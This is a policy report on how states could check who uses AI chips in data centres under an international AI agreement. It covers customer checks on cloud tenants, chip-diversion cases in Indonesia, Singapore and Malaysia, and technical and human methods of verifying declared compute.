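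The team repeated the emails in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total to more than 12,000, and Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared the results with changes in countries' rules. Inspectors under an AI agreement could use the same method by posing as risky tenants, asking providers in every member state for a few thousand chips, and counting how many providers ask who they are.

The comparison with computing is limited because anyone can email thousands of company-formation firms at almost no cost, but few companies can offer thousands of connected AI chips for rent. In 2024 three American companies had about two-thirds of the cloud market. A customer turned away by several of them would have fewer alternatives than someone shopping for a shell company.

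### Registers of owners

A provider that knows a customer's name still has to find out who owns the customer. Many governments keep registers of beneficial owners that could help, but several European governments restricted access to theirs after the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that opening the registers to the general public interfered too seriously with owners' privacy.

In Italy, even officials lack access to the register of beneficial owners. In an evaluation adopted in February, FATF (2026) found the country's ordinary business register useful, but that register leaves out shareholders' voting rights and other forms of control, according to ACAMS's *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard*. FATF told Italy to restore access to the separate register of beneficial owners or give public authorities another quick way to obtain the information.

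Suppose Italy had to identify who controlled a tenant in a Milan data center. The business register might show that an Italian held 90% of the shares, but not that a contract gave a foreign investor most of the votes. The operator would probably have consulted the same register and recorded the Italian as the owner.

RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review* reports that FATF upgraded Malaysia's ratings in 2025 for its rules on identifying who owns companies and trusts. Malaysia had revised its definition of a beneficial owner in 2024. FATF now rates the country at least "largely compliant" with all 40 of its recommendations, but it could not yet fully assess whether some of the new measures worked. The emails to company-formation firms are a good reason not to assume they do.

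### What researchers expected of cloud checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers, much as banks do. Officials would set a computing threshold and adjust it over time so that the checks applied only to developers of the most advanced models. Clear rules would specify which records providers had to keep and which high-risk customers they had to report. The government would need enough expertise to run and enforce the scheme, and would persuade other countries to adopt similar checks.

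A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records, they would protect customers' models from theft, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, published the same year, Allison and Triolo (2024) doubted how much providers could verify. A provider can see that a customer is using a lot of computing, but it would probably have to rely on the customer to report how it tests its models and whether it has been hacked. Allison and Triolo were also unsure whether officials could judge the risk from this information.

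Much of this plan never took effect, and the November 2026 rule puts the first duty on chip sellers instead of cloud companies. Meanwhile, journalists had learned more about how customers were obtaining the computing.

### Chinese universities and American clouds

In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents that appeared in public Chinese databases over the previous year. It found that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought American technology or cloud services that the United States restricted, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, which republished the story. Four named Amazon Web Services, but they bought its services from Chinese intermediaries, not from Amazon.

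Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through a company called Yunda Technology, and the tender did not specify the project. Even at $2 per chip-hour, the money would have bought only 14,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what a run at the MIRI draft's limit needs.

In March 2024, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued a tender for 500 servers with eight A100s each. At full speed, those 4,000 chips would reach the MIRI limit in about nine days. A company in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters could not find out whose servers it was offering. In May, the United States added the university to its Entity List, partly because the university had acquired technology for quantum computing that could help China's military. Organizations on the list need a licence to receive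 American technology.

Renting chips through the cloud did not violate US rules at the time, and Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws. Its customer records may have been accurate, since a check on Yunda would have found a real company. Reuters discovered the end users only because state-linked Chinese institutions had published what they wanted to buy, which a private company would not normally do.

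### INF Tech in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up developing AI for finance and health care, had gained access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the investigation. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American server maker. Aivres found a customer, INF Tech, for the Indonesian telecom company Indosat, then sold Indosat 32 racks of the chips for about $100 million. The servers were in Jakarta by October 2025.

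Asia Times describes the Journal's reporting that month differently, saying that some servers built by Aivres went on from Southeast Asia to China. Counting the racks in Jakarta would reveal such a diversion, but checking the tenant's identity would not.

The companies involved seem to have known whom they were dealing with. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received the chips, and Indosat had a contract directly with INF Tech. Indosat's chief executive said all foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulation. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, reportedly took part in the negotiations, but the university did not sign the contract. An operator that recorded only the signatory would have had no reason to ask whether Fudan would also use the chips.

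Lawyers considered the Jakarta deal legal in 2025. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). INF Tech would therefore have needed a licence to buy the racks through an Indonesian subsidiary, but Indosat is not its subsidiary. If BIS's claim that its 2023 rules already covered rented chips stands, the deal was legal only if INF Tech used no more than half of the site's computing.

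The November 2026 rule is easier to apply. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates one of these racks at about 2.6 million TPP, so the 32 racks total about 83 million, almost seven times the threshold. Indosat would need a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving INF Tech at that level. The 2024 American proposal would probably have missed the deal, because it covered only American cloud companies and their resellers. Its threshold for reporting a training run was probably also far too high. At 40% of their peak speed, the 2,304 chips would need about 18 months to reach 10^26 operations, but less than six days to reach the MIRI limit.

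Indonesia's government says its use of AI chips violates no international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). That is probably right, since no treaty required the government to find out what the chips in Jakarta were being used for. If it had promised to explain its declared capacity, it could have obtained INF Tech's name from Indosat in a day. The government would then have had to ask INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, what it had trained and whether anyone else had used the chips.

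### Four ways a check can fail

A tenant may give a false identity, as the 21 invented customers did. This problem prompted American plans for cloud checks. In 2020, hackers linked to Russia were found to have broken into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021, President Trump ordered rules to identify foreign cloud customers. A hacker may need only one server for a day, but renting 2,000 chips for 60 days would cost about $5.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. A customer spending that much would normally have to negotiate with sales staff and pay through a bank that had made its own checks. For a large training run, a false identity is therefore probably the least likely way for identification to fail, but if one succeeded, the host state would have nobody to question.

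More often the tenant will be a real company with genuine papers and a hidden owner. The owner might hold shares through relatives, keep each holding below 25%, or control the company through a loan. A seller's ownership can be just as unclear. Tom's Hardware notes that Aivres does not publish its ownership, while Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Inspur, a Chinese technology company that the United States has blacklisted, owns 33% of it. If the tenant's owner stays hidden, the host state may send its questions to the wrong government, and anyone adding up a parent company's chips across several countries will miss some.

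A tenant that is open about its ownership can still resell the computing. Amazon could learn about Shenzhen University from the sale only if Yunda passed on its name. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that intermediaries may obscure who finally receives the computing, and that operators may also share machines among customers and move work between connected sites. A host state can trace a chain of resellers only if each one kept a list of its clients. With three resellers in three countries, it would need help from three governments.

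Resale can matter less when the buyer can only use a finished model. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens, the units of text that AI models process, through a local company to use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, although OpenAI says that it does not support its own services in China. The university could send requests to a model but had no control over the chips, so the purchase would be irrelevant to a cap on training.

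Finally, a customer that identified itself honestly can later change how it uses the chips. Suppose a drug company rents 3,000 chips to simulate molecules and six months later uses them to train a language model above the cap. Its name and owners have not changed, so a second identity check would find nothing. The November rule requires BIS's permission for some changes of use, but it would not apply if a Swiss drug company with no Chinese clients switched to training a forbidden model. The operator would have to notice the switch from technical signals or regularly ask the company what it was running, and the company could lie.

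### Objections to checking customers

Cloud companies object to the cost. An earlier attempt to write American rules stalled at the start of the Biden administration after the industry resisted. Allison and Triolo wrote that officials could defend the 2024 version as narrowly targeted, since it would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. That defense was fair for the reports on training runs but weaker for the identity checks, which would have covered every foreign customer. The November 2026 rule also requires broad checks, because small Chinese customers count together towards its threshold. An agreement could require full checks only above some number of chips per customer. This would be cheaper, but customers trying to evade the checks would know how small to keep each account.

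Identity checks may also drive customers to providers that ask fewer questions. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu already compete with the American companies in some markets, especially in poorer countries. BIS's answer is to apply the rule to American chips in any foreign data center, so a Chinese customer gains little by moving from Indonesia to Portugal. The customer could still turn to a provider with Chinese chips. Host states may lose business too. Maxwell Abbott, an adviser in Singapore quoted in The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026), thinks the new controls might slow Nvidia's investment in Southeast Asia and its sales to data centers there. If all the large host states applied the same checks, customers would have fewer places to go, and no host would lose much by being strict. Egan and Heim already wanted other countries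 to join so that the scheme would be effective in the long term.

The privacy objection to customer checks is that they would let a government watch how foreigners use the cloud. Under the 2024 proposal, the US government could also have ordered a cloud company to close a foreign customer's account. Allison and Triolo expected the proposal to remind Europeans of the CLOUD Act and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. A group of French AI experts had already warned President Macron that it raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance". European privacy activists might also use the proposal to challenge transfers of personal data to the United States.

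Privacy concerns about customer checks are partly answered by the fact that the checks need not involve access to anybody's files, and hardly any private individual rents hundreds of chips. But customer companies have individual owners, and the European court's ruling on ownership registers protected such people. An agreement could respect the ruling by letting inspectors see owners' names without publishing them.

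Allison and Triolo suggested that AI developers report their training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed criteria. Cloud companies would confirm that the developers had reported, without routinely sending the US government details of the runs. Fewer sensitive records would then cross borders, which governments outside the United States would find easier to accept. But if a ministry had secretly ordered a forbidden run, its own government would decide what to tell the others. The cloud company would therefore still have to keep its own record of the customer and the chip-hours, and inspectors would need a right to see it.

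## What happened when Malaysia and Singapore were asked who uses their chips?

Singapore and Malaysia have both had to answer questions like these in public, about whole industries instead of one tenant. Singapore is a trading hub where companies order many chips that go elsewhere. Malaysia has cheap electricity and a large share of the region's data centers. Foreign officials and journalists therefore mainly asked Singapore where the chips had gone and Malaysia who was using them.

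### Singapore's answer about the bills

Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025 American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Nvidia had attributed 22% of its revenue for August to October 2024 to Singapore, making it the company's largest market after the United States.

Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, replied in Parliament on 18 February. The government's checks so far indicated that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). Most of these products served large companies and the government itself. Tan explained in the ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr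 Tan See Leng* (2025) that the 22% of revenue attributed to Singapore reflected where Nvidia's customers were billed. Global firms often buy through a regional office and have the goods sent elsewhere. Jamus Lim, an opposition member, accepted that this was legitimate accounting but warned that the imbalance invited action from abroad.

Tan's figures were a good answer to whether Singapore had the chips, but they did not show where the chips went for at least 21 of the 22 percentage points, or about 95% of the sales billed there. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, did not claim that the government knew more. He said Singapore enforces export controls that groups of countries have agreed, but has no legal duty to enforce another country's own controls, so "the onus is on that company" to obey them. He added that Singapore would look more deeply at the data if a trading partner raised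 concerns. UN experts expect much the same of states in cyberspace.

The percentages also cover only Nvidia's own sales. If a Singaporean company buys finished servers from an American maker such as Supermicro, Nvidia's customer may be the server maker. Such servers could pass through Singapore without affecting either percentage, and the police were already investigating some of them.

### Servers that went on to Malaysia

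In February 2025 the Singapore police and customs began investigating several companies for possibly making false declarations when they bought servers. One was Megaspeed International, a cloud company registered in Singapore. On 3 March a minister said that servers sent to Malaysia, probably containing Nvidia chips, might have been bound for somewhere else, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025).

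Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in a statement on the Megaspeed case, explains why the investigation was difficult. The companies had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the Singapore market. To find out whether the servers had then left Malaysia, contrary to the declarations, the police needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. Supermicro gave them limited cooperation. The police and prosecutors asked the US authorities for help on 7 July 2025, and the police have repeated the request several times since September 2025, but Singapore says it has received little help.

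The United States had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when American officials came to inspect the company. Until then, the two governments had been investigating it separately.

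Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud. In February 2026, the police concluded that they lacked evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations, though they believed she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The Standard's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* reports that Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. The US Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against the company in a joint statement in November 2026.

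Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that Singapore still did not have full information on the chips' eventual destinations. He said the government had asked the United States for information, but "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore has a capable police force and a strong interest in protecting its reputation, but after 21 months it could not give a complete answer. Singapore and the United States are now working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement.

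### Malaysia in November 2026

Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Malaysia's then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had formed a task force. Malaysian police opened an inquiry the next month. Since 14 July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country, but not to import them.

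New reports about Megaspeed revived interest in the country's data centers in November 2026. According to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, the company reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026 and allegedly shipped them to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia to serve Chinese customers. The joint US statement says Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, so either the later purchases went through other sellers or one of these accounts is wrong. Megaspeed denies any illicit trade.

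On 10 November the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation. He had seen no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Two days later he said that 55 of the 117 data center projects Malaysia had approved were operating, and that a new law would make operators disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

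On 13 November the trade ministry denied that it had cleared either company. Megaspeed had been saying that inspections by American and Malaysian officials, and by Nvidia, had found no wrongdoing. The ministry replied that its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were part of its regular monitoring and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared". It was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country illegally. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day there was no sign that any had.

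The next day the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, revealed the police inquiry that had been open since April 2025. He said it was examining whether Malaysia had served as a transit hub. He did not say what the police had found or whether they were investigating Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. His statement and Johari's of 10 November can both be true, but a foreign government that had relied on Johari's would have been surprised by Saifuddin's four days later.

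On 18 November Johari told data center operators to comply with the new US rule on remote access, which took effect the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Five days earlier, his ministry had repeated that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. He was also asking Washington whether the licensing requirements covered services that data centers provide to third parties.

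The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. On 20 November YTL Power called suggestions that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. It said it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity under arrangements that complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls. A landlord could truthfully say this even if a tenant had given Alibaba remote access, so the denial does not settle the Times's allegation about Speedmatrix.

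On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies on its Entity List, citing the risk that they would divert advanced computing technology. Malaysia responded the next day by announcing a notice advising all its data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven firms. In written answers reported the same day, Johari said his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their China-based customers and was still gathering them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

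By the end of the month, Johari was asking Nvidia to be transparent about its buyers so that Malaysia could enforce its rules, *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports. In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Singapore-based operator DayOne was ending a lease that gave Speedmatrix 18 megawatts of capacity, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*.

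### Estimates of Chinese use

Malaysian rules did not require data centers to reveal their end users, so the figures for Chinese use were estimates by people in industry and government. People in the business told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market. Several industry and government sources in the newspaper's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* estimate that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. The state has roughly 60% of Malaysia's data centers. If it has the same share of capacity, ByteDance would account for 54% of the national total, slightly more than the first estimate for all Chinese customers.

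Someone familiar with DayOne said that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of the company's 2.3 gigawatts of customer bookings, and used DayOne's facilities for ordinary processors, not AI work. Neither figure measures the use of AI chips. Lee Ting Han, the Johor state official responsible for investment, was unsure how much of the state's computing capacity companies barred by the United States had leased.

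Researchers abroad could not be much more precise. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to foreign data centers, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia, would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026. It called this computing "hard to measure" because cloud providers and data center developers rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian report.

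### Who had the answers?

The Malaysian government had approved the 117 projects and knew how much electricity they might need. Customs had import declarations, but it is unclear how precisely they described the chips. The trade ministry knew that Speedmatrix rented space and brought in its own servers. It also knew enough about data center tenants to correct the American blacklist, which named three companies under Malaysia. One of them, PT Megaspeed International, was an Indonesian company that did not operate or rent a data center in Malaysia.

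The Business Times found from filings in the company register that MSFusion, the other blacklisted Malaysian firm, had changed hands. In 2024 Megaspeed had listed it as a wholly owned subsidiary, but by 2026 its only shareholder was a company in the Cayman Islands. The newspaper also reported that Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which had pledged its computer equipment as security. A lender's claim on the machines does not show that Alibaba ever used them, but an inspector could have learned from it whom to ask.

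Operators had the leases and knew how much power each tenant had reserved. Some may also have known how much of their business was Chinese, because Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some customer information and limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, which they cannot do without tracking that share. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian research firm MBSB Research, pointed out that most operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients and that the government had never required them to disclose this information.

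Another operator, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, after the United States opened its investigation and nine months before Johari said he had no credible evidence. Bridge may have known only that its tenant was a legal and commercial risk, but its decision was a warning sign that a ministry in regular contact with operators could have noticed.

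Speedmatrix's accounts and usage logs probably contained the names of whoever used the chips in its halls. A colocation operator normally cannot see these records, so gathering customer information from operators would miss them. But Speedmatrix is a Malaysian company, so the government could have asked it for the records without another country's help, if Malaysian law gave officials the power to demand them. The checks the trade ministry announced were about re-exports, because its permit rule covers chips leaving the country. Megaspeed hired an American law firm to inventory its chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. A complete inventory could show that no chips were missing, but not who had used them remotely.

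### What the electricity figures can show

The planned law would let officials compare chip imports with electricity use, but the result would depend heavily on which electricity figure they used. Johari said on 4 November that the 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. The energy ministry expects the whole country to need 22,500 megawatts in 2027, with data centers using 11% of it, or about 2,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. The approved maximum is more than nine times that expected use. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the approved maximum would supply 23.5 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI counts only about 20 million frontier AI chips in the world.

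Most of the gap probably comes from the 62 projects not yet operating and from buildings not yet full. According to a former manager of a Malaysian project, operators also reserve far more power than they need, to fix the price before demand arrives. Johari told Parliament in October that operators would have to pay for contracted electricity even if they did not use it. That might make reservations more realistic, but one could still learn little about chips from them.

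Metered power use is more informative. Suppose an operator reports importing 10,000 H100s, which would need about ten megawatts when busy, but the site has drawn only two megawatts for six months. Either most of the chips are idle or they are somewhere else, so an inspector has good reason to count them. A reading of ten megawatts would prove much less, because ordinary processors could be using the power while the H100s were elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* also warns that a chip's power draw varies in practice and that a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan.

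A similar check might help with Megaspeed. At the MIRI draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, $4.8 billion would buy around 150,000 of them, which would need about 150 megawatts. DayOne's lease to Speedmatrix covers 18 megawatts. Malaysia and Indonesia could add up the power that all of Megaspeed's landlords had supplied and see whether it was enough to run the chips. If it was not, Megaspeed would have a specific discrepancy to explain, though some chips might still be in a warehouse waiting for a building.

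None of this would identify users, and national totals are far too coarse to reveal an individual large user. A data center would pass the November rule's threshold with 758 H100s, which need about three-quarters of a megawatt, or 0.05% of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts.

### The planned disclosure law

The Digital Ministry is drafting the bill and expects it to reach Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Operators would have to disclose where their facilities are, who operates them, who their very large (hyperscale) customers are, how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. This would considerably improve on a system that did not require operators to name any customers.

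However, the law as described would miss much of what happened in the Speedmatrix case. If officials applied the customer requirement to a colocation building, they might learn that Speedmatrix was a tenant, which they already knew, but not who rented computing from it. Operators would have to report imports and power, but not how many chip-hours each customer used. It is also unclear whether they would have to declare chips that arrived before the law takes effect.

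Johari says that operators will have to declare only chips that are subject to US export controls. This makes sense for a government trying to satisfy Washington, but it would be a poor way to declare capacity under an AI agreement. A data center full of Chinese chips could fall outside the register, and so could an older chip that can still train models if the United States relaxed its controls on it. An agreement would need its own definition of a reportable chip, such as the MIRI draft's threshold, which applies regardless of who made the chip.

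Tan, the analyst, wants a secure, confidential reporting channel so that officials can identify the affected facilities without exposing commercially sensitive information. Operators would probably report more honestly if they trusted the channel. Other countries would see only what Malaysia chose to share.

### How far the lesson transfers

The American questions were about which companies had the chips and whether they were Chinese, not how much computing each job used. In November, a Malaysian laboratory could therefore have trained a forbidden model without attracting attention, while a Chinese shopping site might have had to explain its use of the chips.

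Malaysia had also never promised to know who used its data centers. No law required it to ask for customer data, so its lack of that data is weak evidence of what it could find out if it tried. Singapore's experience is more discouraging, because its police were using criminal powers and still depended on records in other countries. An AI agreement could help by requiring its members to share such records, including those held by the accusing state.

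American pressure is unlikely to work as well in every country. The United States can withhold chips that operators in Malaysia badly need, and banks dislike lending to companies with blacklisted tenants. DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, shortly after the listing, and told them it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days. A country that made its own chips would be less vulnerable to a similar threat, and its operators might keep a suspicious tenant.

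Removing a tenant can also remove the evidence of how it used its chips. Speedmatrix brings its own servers, so when a lease ends, it can take them away along with any logs stored on them. Malaysia's notice advised operators to stop serving the seven firms, but reports of the notice mention no instruction to preserve records first. If inspectors later asked how the chips had been used, the operator might have only the lease, the visitor log and the electricity bills.

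## What would make a state's explanation believable, and what if part of it is missing?

A lease, a visitor log and a year of electricity bills prove that a tenant was in the building and used power. To prove more, a government has to arrange for better evidence before anyone asks for it, and that evidence has to convince a rival that suspects it of lying.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle be enough on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff whom inspectors interview, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, but that a cheat could probably evade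 the equipment until researchers solve a long list of problems.

These layers test a state's account of its computing, but the state first has to produce an account detailed enough to test, which is mostly a matter of law and bookkeeping.

### Records that outlast the tenant

The easiest part to set up is a national authority with the power to demand records. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests requiring a licence for data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 chips. To keep it, they would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse computing to unlicensed AI developers, and report customers who were training the most advanced models. Regulators could compare these reports to spot a developer that had split its training among several providers. None of this needs new technology, but the authority's powers show only that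 the state was able to find out what a customer did, not that it did so.

The authority also needs the companies to keep the records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' text for a month would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing it with a large model. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost, since some AI companies sell a service in which they promise to store no customer data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for perhaps only a few days, storing a random sample, or letting large customers hold their own copies.

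Data kept for only a few days would be gone when an accusation arrives six months later. The state could require companies to keep for years the customer names, billing records and lists of which chips each customer used, as India does for customer details, and let them delete the contents of the work much sooner. An investigator would then know who had rented the chips but have nothing to check the customer's explanation of the work against.

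*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a possible way to check an explanation later without giving outsiders the tenant's secrets in the meantime. An outside verifier would record timestamped hashes of all the traffic entering and leaving a data center. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. It changes if anybody alters the data, but nobody can work out the contents from it. If a question came up later, the operator would have to produce data that matched the hashes and show that its declared jobs explained that traffic. This would stop a tenant from inventing a harmless history after the event.

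The method is still at the research stage. It does not determine whether a declared job was allowed or look for hidden data centers, and it cannot recover data a tenant has deleted. If a tenant left and took its data, the state would have hashes but no data to check them against, though it would know how much was missing and whose it was.

### Totals that somebody has checked

Next, the state needs total chip-hours for large training runs, smaller training runs, answering users' requests, work unrelated to AI, idle time and whatever is left over. How many of these categories outsiders must check depends on what the state promised. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on the number of chips a company owns doesn't require anyone to check how the chips are used. A cap on training requires reliable totals for training and everything else, but a closer look only at the training.

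Ordinary auditors can do part of this now. They can compare the totals with invoices and bank payments, and judge whether a claim is plausible, such as Baker and colleagues' example of a large AI company that says it spent $1 billion on weather simulations. But someone determined to cheat can forge documents.

Checking the totals against the chips is harder, because a chip's rate of computation is difficult to measure from outside. Baker and colleagues put utilization anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's top speed, so an honest tenant's account can look incomplete. Suppose a verifier confirms that a tenant trained a model with 10^25 operations. At 50% utilization, which is common in training, the job would take about 5.6 million chip-hours on H100s. If the tenant reached only 35%, it would take about 8 million, and a verifier who assumed 50% would find 2.4 million hours of honest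 work unexplained.

If the verifier generously assumed 35% for everybody, a team that reached 50% could declare the same job and hide other work in the 2.4 million hours it saved. Baker and colleagues would prefer to assume good engineering and offer technical help to anyone who falls short. That seems right, but a state with many tenants would still have an unintended gap in its accounts.

### Signed logs and repeated jobs

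Chips can already sign attestations of their software, but an owner could show only the harmless ones. Baker and colleagues therefore want to use secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would issue a certificate for every job, which the owner could not skip or delete. Only a limited version of such certificates exists, and the designers still have to work out how to recognise a disguised model or dataset.

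The record of secure hardware isn't encouraging either. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module despite its high certification. If today's chips proved unsafe for this purpose, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of that expense. One kind would be a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip that could, for example, save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about devices that read the traffic between chips. Manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware next to the chip to capture all of that traffic, and a simpler tap would capture only part.

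A verifier can re-run samples of the declared work without any changes to the customer's chips. The verifier picks at random two successive copies of the model saved during training and repeats the training between them. If the declaration is true, the result should closely match the later copy. The verifier can check a sample of users' requests or a stretch of a physics simulation in the same way.

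Small differences between runs of the same job are normal, because AI chips may add numbers in a varying order and round them differently, so the verifier has to know how much variation to allow. Dishonest developers can present records from two separate jobs as one, and a random sample will probably miss the join, which is the only place the fault is visible. They can also claim to have run the same job twice, or pad the code with calculations that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues describe a countermeasure for each, such as low-compute tests on every segment and a search for duplicates, but few of these have been tested experimentally, and somebody may invent a new trick.

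Repeating the work also requires computers that both sides accept, since the tenant will not send its model to a rival's computers and the rival will not trust the tenant's. Baker and colleagues propose a building where the verifier supplies and guards the machines, while the other side guards the room and makes sure that hardly any information leaves, perhaps only a pass or a fail. Treaty text cannot substitute for building such a facility, a task Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

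### Inspectors and whistleblowers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It is less optimistic about the most thorough kind of audit, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware, and monitoring designed to catch active deception.

Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who could examine a tenant's code and logs would learn more than from any power sensor. The agreement would have to limit that access, for instance by naming the questions inspectors may ask, having the company's staff accompany them, and keeping all copies in the building.

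Whistleblowers are useful because large AI projects involve many people. The published lists of contributors had 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. An employee who does not know about a forbidden run may still notice that the declaration does not fit her own team's work. Baker and colleagues propose that each company regularly send relevant staff to an office the verifier controls, where each employee could privately read the parts of the declaration that concern her work. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had talked.

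Interviews in the host state are weaker evidence when the tenant is foreign. The host can send its data center staff to be interviewed, and they would know if somebody had moved servers or interfered with a sensor. But the engineers who wrote the training code may be in another country, and the host cannot make them come. Their home state would have to promise to let them attend. Baker and colleagues admit that a government might defeat the interviews anyway by keeping its project small and picking loyal staff.

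### A gap of five percent

Suppose a state has declared 100,000 H100-equivalents and, using all the evidence it can get, its authority has explained 95% of the year's chip-hours. The unexplained 5% equals 5,000 H100s running all year.

At 40% utilization, 5,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 1.5 × 10^25 over 90 days and 6 × 10^25 over a year. Whether this is alarming depends on the agreement's limit.

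| Limit on one training run | Chip-hours needed | Largest yearly gap that would rule out such a run | Runs that a 5% gap could hide in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (MIRI draft) | 0.7 million | 0.08% | 62 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold for notification) | 7 million | 0.8% | 6 |
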